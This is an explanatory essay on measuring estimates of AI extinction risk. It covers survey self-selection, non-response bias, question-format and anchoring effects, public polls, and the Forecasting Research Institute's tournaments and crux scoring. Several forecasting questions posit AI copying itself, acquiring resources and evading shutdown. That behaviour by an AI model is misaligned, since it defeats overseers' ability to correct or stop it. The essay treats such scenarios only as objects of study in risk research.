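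Self-selection into safety work makes it harder to tell whether learning about AI safety raises people's estimates of the risk. Suppose 100 students take a course on AI safety, and it changes nobody's mind. Half of them put the risk at 1% and half at 20%. Ten of the worried students and one of the others go on to work in AI safety, and within a few years the remaining 89 have forgotten most of the terms they learned. A survey would then find a median of 20% among those who know the terms and 1% among the rest, as if knowledge had made people worry.

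Field thinks sceptics may not know enough about safety research, but many AI researchers think worried people misunderstand AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of those who answered said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Both views could be partly right. The most concerned participants in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning.

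A better study would recruit students before they choose a specialism and randomly assign some to a full course on AI safety. It would test whether they can explain the arguments and objections, instead of asking whether they recognise the names. Students who can accurately explain the case for high risk and still reject it would be especially informative, because unfamiliarity can't explain their view.

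### What specialists worry about most

University College London researchers got a very different picture of expert opinion when they asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 of the answers and reports that only about 3% concerned existential risk. The share was about the same in academia and industry. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

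The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand, and placed "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Some of those answers probably also describe an existential catastrophe. Together with the 3.4% for existential risk, these three categories total at most 10.4%. The true total may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category, which is why the percentages for all categories add up to about 137%.

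Karanam presents the result as a corrective to media hype about extinction. The result shows that few AI researchers think of extinction first, but it doesn't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely. As with voters' priorities, a person's main worry can be something much more probable, such as misinformation.

Researchers also express more concern about powerful AI when a survey lists it as a possible concern. According to Portfolio, 46% of respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts survey said that a scenario about powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure for the easy spread of false information was 83%. In both surveys, misinformation worried more researchers than runaway AI did.

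In another recent study, specialists in AI risk estimated the chances of catastrophe rather than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continues.

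This study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would meet that definition because it cost more than $100 billion, so these estimates can't be compared with a P(doom). The highest estimate, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%.

The Delphi results may also show an effect of specialising. Experts rated severity only for risks in their areas of expertise, but could choose any three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or that the severity scale misses something people care about. If the first explanation is right, knowing a risk well can make it seem smaller. The comparison is only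 suggestive, because the two rankings came from different questions.

### Who answers

Most of the specialists who receive these surveys don't answer them.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Field | 111 | 10% |
| Language-technology researchers, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| University College London | Over 4,000 | 4% |

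The rate for language-technology researchers is the share of everyone the survey was meant to represent, 6,323 people.

A low response rate can bias a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 would put the risk at 1% and 400 would put it at 10%. The true median is 1%. If one in ten of the first group and one in five of the second reply, the survey gets 60 answers of 1% and 80 of 10%. The response rate is 14%, which is normal for this kind of survey, and the median is 10%. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same wrong median with a smaller margin of error.

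In 2023, AI Impacts tried to prevent selection bias by paying participants and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have left because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and the subject may have put some of them off. The organisation's links to the AI safety community could also have attracted worried people or repelled sceptics. In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, tested invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and response rates hardly changed.

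AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average person, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so this can't have moved the median far. Even if all the missing women had answered 0%, the median would only have fallen to the answer now at about the 48th percentile. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as average. They gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate probably made the overall result slightly too low.

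The strongest of these checks is the 5% median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, which shows that AI safety enthusiasts didn't push the overall median up to 5%. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away, because a researcher who finds the subject silly has probably not thought about it much and won't appear in either group. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined to take part because of how AI Impacts framed its questions.

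AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't respond because of their opinions. With a response rate of 15%, that would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have said 0%, and the other non-respondents are like the people who answered, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the survey, which AI Impacts reports was also 5%. So many researchers answer exactly 5% that moderate non-response bias barely affects the median. A much larger group of non-respondents would have to be sceptics to bring it down to 1%.

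The rise in the median to 10% in 2024 is less reliable. The response rate fell by a third, and AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents for the analysis. Only 51% of those who answered gave at least 10%, so a small change in who replied could have raised the median without anyone changing their mind.

People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts finds participants through published papers and these companies have been publishing less in the venues it uses. AI Impacts therefore never invites some of the people who know most about the newest systems, and paying participants or keeping the invitation vague can't correct for that.

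## Experiments on question format and reference points

Non-response can move a survey's median by a few percentage points, but a change in how people gave their answers once moved a median by a factor of 600,000. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Williams wrote with FRI. When FRI asked them for percentages, their median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

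In a follow-up survey, FRI showed ten reference probabilities to people from the same sample. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
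|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means an expected loss of about 270. A government that believed the first estimate would treat AI as an emergency, while one that believed the second might reasonably spend money on road safety instead.

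But the median can exaggerate how many people changed their answer. In the percentage survey, about half of respondents gave 2% or less for AI. If all of them dropped to 1 in 30 million or below, the median would fall to about 1 in 30 million even if everyone else kept their original answer.

The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage survey and 50% in the follow-up. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the similar ratios suggest that respondents compared AI with other threats fairly consistently, even though they had no steady idea of how large any of the threats are.

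### Why the answers fell

When a survey asks for a percentage, someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely may answer 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, because 0.0000033% looks absurd. In an earlier US survey, Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

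A format with more room lets people give a smaller number, but it doesn't determine how much smaller. The examples may have done that through anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their estimate. Someone who has heard of people dying from lightning, but never of a species dying from AI, may conclude that extinction must be the rarer event. That comparison is weak because the figure for lightning comes from counting deaths in a large population, and there is no similar count for a technology that nobody has built before.

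The median of 1 in 30 million was also smaller than the chance of a newborn becoming president, so respondents weren't just copying a nearby number. They may have ranked the examples by probability and judged extinction less likely than the ones they remembered.

Many respondents may also have had no estimate until FRI asked for one, in which case they had to base their answer on whatever the survey question included. The Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of AI risk, says that when it asked for extinction probabilities, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

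Some respondents may have misunderstood the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. A worried respondent who made that mistake would enter a very large X and so report a very low risk.

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't separate these explanations. An experiment with four groups could separate them. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X". Within each pair, one group would see rare events, such as lightning deaths, and the other would see common ones, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). If the answers fell only among people who saw rare events, the examples would be the cause. Asking everyone again a month later would show how stable the answers were.

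### Why neither answer is known to be better

Humanity's survival wouldn't show which estimate of P(doom) was right, and forecasts of other very rare events are also hard to test. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that if people forecast many one-in-a-billion events, probably none will occur, and the person who said 1% will look no worse than the person who said one in a million.

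Psychology doesn't settle the question either, because people misjudge very small probabilities in both directions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), a post about FRI's plans after the tournament, explains that people usually treat such probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The 2% could therefore be too high because the survey drew attention to extinction, and the 1 in 30 million could be too low because the examples made extinction seem like another freak accident.

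The follow-up's answer for extinction from any cause looks too low if taken literally. At a constant rate, a risk of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100 implies that humanity would survive for more than a billion years on average. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which would imply a risk of about 1 in 13,000 by 2100. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, which should lower their risk, but nuclear weapons raise it. None of this supports the 2% estimate for AI, because the fossil record provides no evidence about the risk from machines.

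FRI plans to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, and to check whether the forecasters' answers contradict each other. Such tests could show which format helps people distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. They would not show whether people who do well on simulated events can estimate the probability of a real event without precedent.

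### Order and wording in opinion polls

Questions about concern seem less sensitive to format than questions about probability. When YouGov redesigned its extinction poll in April 2023, the share of Americans who were concerned stayed at 46%. The new version dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about pausing AI later.

Answers were stable partly because respondents chose among four levels of concern, which gave them no way to give an answer 600,000 times smaller. The redesign also combined several changes, some of which may have cancelled each other out. Removing the mention of "profound risks" could have lowered concern, while asking about the end of humanity first could have raised it.

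People in the same poll were also more likely to express concern when the question named a cause. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about one way for humanity to end without having expressed concern about humanity ending. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, since concern isn't a probability, but naming a cause evidently brought something to mind that the general question hadn't.

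YouGov also ran an experiment on a different question, randomly assigning respondents to one of three wordings that asked whether to pause some kinds of AI development for six months.

| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' call for a pause and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics' arguments | 60% | 20% |
| Earlier poll: technology leaders' call and their fears | 69% | 13% |

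YouGov concludes that wording had little effect. With about 333 people per version, the experiment rules out a large effect, but it could easily have missed an effect of five points. Support for a pause differed more between the two polls, by 8 points under the same wording. The earlier poll came soon after the technology leaders published their letter. In the later one, people had just considered nine ways humanity could end. The date or the question order could explain the difference, though it would be surprising if thinking about extinction had made people less supportive of a pause.

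### Buttons, sliders and arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test in which the way people entered a number affected their answer. About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. They entered their estimates by typing in a box, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range of values.

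The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, but people who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates. AI Impacts thinks buttons labelled "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and acceptable. The question didn't include examples like FRI's lightning strikes, so offering low ranges seems to be enough to lower estimates somewhat, though AI Impacts saw nothing like a 600,000-fold drop.

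People using sliders changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to return a slider to a forgotten position. A study that measured persuasion with sliders would count some of these accidental changes as changes of mind.

The arguments had little effect. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If increases and decreases were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. One of the eleven texts was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it third most compelling, but it was among the three least effective at raising estimates. They may have found it a good argument about music. Each text had only about 45 readers, so the rankings are unreliable.

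An appeal to expert opinion, which gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, did worst at raising estimates. As a reader of the post pointed out, people who started above 5% may have moved down towards it. They could have been anchoring on the number or sensibly deferring to experts. To find out which, researchers could show 5% to another group as a number drawn at random. Any movement towards it in that group would be anchoring, because a random number carries no information about AI.

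Counterarguments may have had a larger effect than arguments. In the first poll, where each argument came with objections, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates went up overall. These numbers are small, however. Most newcomers in the Harvard audience mentioned earlier also raised their estimates, even though they heard counterarguments too. They had listened to a whole talk by someone who believed the argument, while AI Impacts' participants read a short text online.

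Some answers are hard to interpret as reasoning. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Even though AI researchers are used to probabilities, the wording of a question affects their answers. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and asked others for the probability that the event would happen by a given year. A researcher who thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 should answer "2060" when asked for the year with a 50% probability, and "50%" when asked for the probability by 2060. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents didn't treat the two questions as equivalent, and that there is no clear guidance on which gives more accurate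 predictions.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a bigger difference in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is about five times the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A reader who compares one survey's date for "all tasks" with another's for "all jobs" could mistake a change of wording for a large change of opinion.

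The same survey varied its question about extinction or similar disempowerment. When the question was about AI advances in general, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When it was about people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. As with the rise in 2024, the doubled median overstates the effect. According to a passage from the paper in BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

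In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and focused on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of risks. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines better than people at every task will eventually exist. Dietterich said that almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

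He is right about the assumptions in those questions. If a researcher gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if they do, her overall estimate of extinction by this route is 5%. Quoting the 10% without the assumption makes her P(doom) look twice as high. But the survey's main extinction question asked about future AI advances without assuming that such machines would exist. Most respondents expected them anyway, so the assumption can't account for much of the 5% median.

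Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. More detail might not have lowered the estimates, because researchers gave higher answers to the question about losing control, which specified a mechanism in general terms.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also pointed out that she had written a detailed case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She defended asking the question but didn't answer Dietterich's complaint that few respondents perform a careful risk analysis before answering. Both could be right, since the survey can show what researchers say about the risk even if their answers are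 poor evidence about the risk itself.

### Open questions and prompted ones

Researchers can avoid suggesting AI to respondents by asking them to name causes of extinction themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots.

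The difference between the two formats is larger than it looks, because people seem to have chosen about two items from YouGov's list, while nearly everyone filled all three of Rethink Priorities' spaces. AI therefore made up about 3% of the answers to the open question and more than 8% of the choices from the list. Climate change was instead more common in the open question (58%) than on the list (38%).

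Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons for the difference. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a pollster's list and realize that the answer is acceptable. An anonymous survey could help distinguish between these explanations by asking people afterwards whether they had considered AI and why they had left it out.

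An open question can also track change over time. The Existential Risk Observatory put nearly the same question to about 300 Americans in each survey. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey. The last rise is unlikely to be due to chance, though the participants came from an online research platform and weren't necessarily typical of the country. In April 2023, when 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI, 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about it ending humanity. Most people who say they are worried about extinction from AI probably wouldn't have raised the subject themselves.

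Worry that appears only after a prompt may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling. They could not rate every message as extremely important, so this method removes the effect that a general tendency to worry has on ordinary rating scales.

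Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest overall and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.

A low score is compatible with a high P(doom). The method measures only how messages compare, so the least compelling of six themes could still be compelling. Someone may also expect AI to cause extinction but think that a petition won't stop it. Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence can affect the result a lot. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which was about zero without it, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and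 colleagues suggest that the extinction messages did badly because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine dangers they haven't experienced, but their test wasn't designed to show why.

### Could format create gaps between groups?

If a question format changes every group's estimates by the same factor, the ratio between groups stays the same. Suppose one group's median is 4% and another's is 2%, and a new format divides both by 600,000. The gap in percentage points almost disappears, but the first group's median is still twice the second's.

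Effects that differ between groups are more troublesome. Imagine two groups that both say 2% when they answer in percentages. After seeing the lightning example, the first group's estimate falls by the full factor of 600,000, or about 5.8 powers of ten, to 1 in 30 million. The second group is slightly less sensitive, and its estimate falls by 90% as much on that scale, or about 5.2 powers of ten, to roughly 1 in 8 million. A pollster who used only the format with the lightning example would find a nearly fourfold gap between groups that gave the same answer in percentages.

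Comfort with numbers is a plausible cause of such differences. Someone who works with small probabilities may write 0.01% where someone else with the same view writes 1%. Format should also sway people with firm opinions about AI less than people who make up an estimate on the spot. Both arguments suggest that format affects specialists and superforecasters less than the public, but how much less is unknown. Format can also change which group seems more worried. On the percentage question, the public's estimate of 2% was above the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but if the superforecasters had kept to 0.38% in the other format, the public's estimate would have been about 100,000 times lower than theirs.

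People also bring their own reference points to a survey. An insurer who prices rare disasters may think of lightning without a prompt from FRI, and a historian may think of empires that fell to better-armed invaders. Supplying examples could bring their estimates closer together by giving both the same starting point, or it could have no effect because their own examples come to mind first.

Open questions that limit the number of answers can create gaps between groups in another way. Rethink Priorities was surprised to find that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them room to name AI, as it may have for Republicans in the 2023 American poll. Suppose a poll allows three answers, and everyone ranks nuclear war first and pandemics second, and has the same view of AI.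 People who put climate change third have no answer left for AI, while people who dismiss climate change will name AI. The poll would then show a political divide over AI when people disagree only about climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests checking this by having voters rate each risk separately.

To test whether question format affects groups differently, pollsters would have to randomly assign formats within each group and survey far more people than usual. A third of YouGov's 1,000 respondents might include 65 adults under 30, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points for that group on a single wording. Comparing how much a change in wording shifts the answers of younger and older adults would be even less precise.

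Without such an experiment, a demographic gap is more believable if it appears in several formats. Women's greater wariness of AI, at least in general attitudes, appears in rating scales, questions about agreement and hypothetical decisions. The age gap in concern about AI causing extinction has less support across formats. YouGov found a 30-point gap when it asked Americans about their concern in 2023. A year later, Rethink Priorities let Britons name their own causes of extinction, and the age difference it reported was over climate change, not AI.

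## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

People usually answer a survey alone and within minutes. A forecasting tournament gives them months and lets them read and challenge each other's reasons. If people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they answered hastily or hadn't heard the other side's arguments, a tournament should bring their estimates closer together.

FRI tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and domain experts worked together on forecasts of AI, nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity, and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for AI.

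| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every other cause of extinction, so part of the gap over AI may come from a general difference in how the two groups judge disasters. But the gap was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or biological threats.

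The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. One exception was when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters expected this in 2035 and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

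The group with the higher risk estimates was therefore closer on this question, but this is little evidence that its extinction forecasts are more accurate, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve at mathematics and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone. Where the two groups made the same short-range forecast, the outcome can't support one group over the other.

Critics thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists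 from think tanks. Another participant, Damien Laird, noticed that discussion declined as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study to address these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community, whose members try to work out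 how to do the most good.

All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than many, and would exclude a scenario in which AI took permanent control of the world but left a hundred million people alive in a working economy.

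The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

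| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited a reason from outside the study, saying that politicians and the public had taken recent AI progress more seriously than they had expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, a few weeks before the study began. A fourth participant gave no reason. A fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing extinction, and so moved some probability to an outcome the question didn't cover.

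Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear whether they moved towards the other group.

Some sceptics raised their estimates for reasons that had little to do with AI. One doubled a very low estimate after seeing that most people's were higher. Another, who started at 0.000001%, saw about a 50% chance of changing that number over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. This sceptic concluded that the current estimate must be too low, and ended the study at 0.0001%. The reasoning is sound, because people who expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

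The sceptics also disagreed widely among themselves in relative terms. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, while the two groups' final medians differed by a factor of about 170. In absolute terms, however, the sceptics' estimates were all within two percentage points of each other, while the concerned participants' estimates spanned more than fifty.

### Did the groups understand each other?

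Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other's arguments. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or agreed about that period but not about the decades after it. Or they might have disagreed about something more general than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

To test the first explanation, FRI asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave mostly the same lists. Both said sceptics think that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong first, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also said concerned participants think that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that AI is progressing fast, and that companies have incentives to be careless.

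A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out one at the top of that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission may not matter much, since only one concerned participant seems to have named that argument in the survey. But it concerns a central difference between the groups, which thought about chains of events in opposite ways.

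Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would be to mix summaries of the case for concern written by both groups and ask concerned participants to pick out the sceptics' summaries. If they couldn't, that would show that the sceptics understood the arguments.

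The study was also a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would. The sceptics read more, heard from more specialists and spent over twice as long on the project, yet their median estimate was still close to one in a thousand. This counts against Alexander's suggestion that more time with the arguments would make superforecasters much more worried.

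### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed about AI risk because they expected different things to happen by 2030, some event in the next few years should be able to settle much of the disagreement. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best of them into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour.

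For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of AI risk if it did. FRI then calculated what their estimate must be if it didn't. It scored each question by its "value of information", which measures how much a person can expect to learn about AI risk from the answer.

An event can score badly in two ways. It may be so unlikely that nobody expects to learn anything from it, or it may be likely but irrelevant. The score therefore weights the size of each possible change of mind by its probability:

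value of information = P(C) × D(yes) + (1 − P(C)) × D(no)

P(C) is the chance that the event happens. D measures how far the answer moves the estimate. If the estimate moves from p to q, then

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

with logarithms to base 10. D is the improvement a person can expect in her log score, a measure of accuracy that depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened.

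Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average her current 20%.

- If the answer is yes, D = 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80), which is about 0.0080.
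- If the answer is no, D = 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80), which is about 0.0027.
- The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

The value of Alice's question means little until we compare it with the value of the best possible question, whose answer would settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance, that question would be worth about 0.217. Alice's question is worth 2.1% as much.

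That is a good score by the study's standards, as the best question for the concerned group had a median score of 2.43% of the maximum and the best for the sceptics scored 1.15%. Questions suited to individual participants scored higher. At least half of the concerned participants had a question that scored 5% or more of the maximum, and at least half of the sceptics had one that scored 9.5% or more.

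The table shows the median answers for seven of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

| Possible event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
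| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.30% |
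| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

Almost nothing in the table would bring a sceptic close to the concerned group's estimates. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3% even after two AI disasters, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage.

Six of the questions had no value for the median person in either group, meaning that person didn't expect the answers to change their estimate. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing, which people often treat as relevant to the case for AI risk.

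The answers about future changes of mind may not be very reliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of AI risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster could show that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten governments into controlling AI in time. People who think of only one of these possibilities will give very different answers from people who think of both.

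Participants also misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of how policymakers and the public had responded.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

FRI also scored each question by how much its answer would narrow the disagreement between two people. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and some version of this question scored highest for 49 of the 121 pairs.

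The pair with the median result were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

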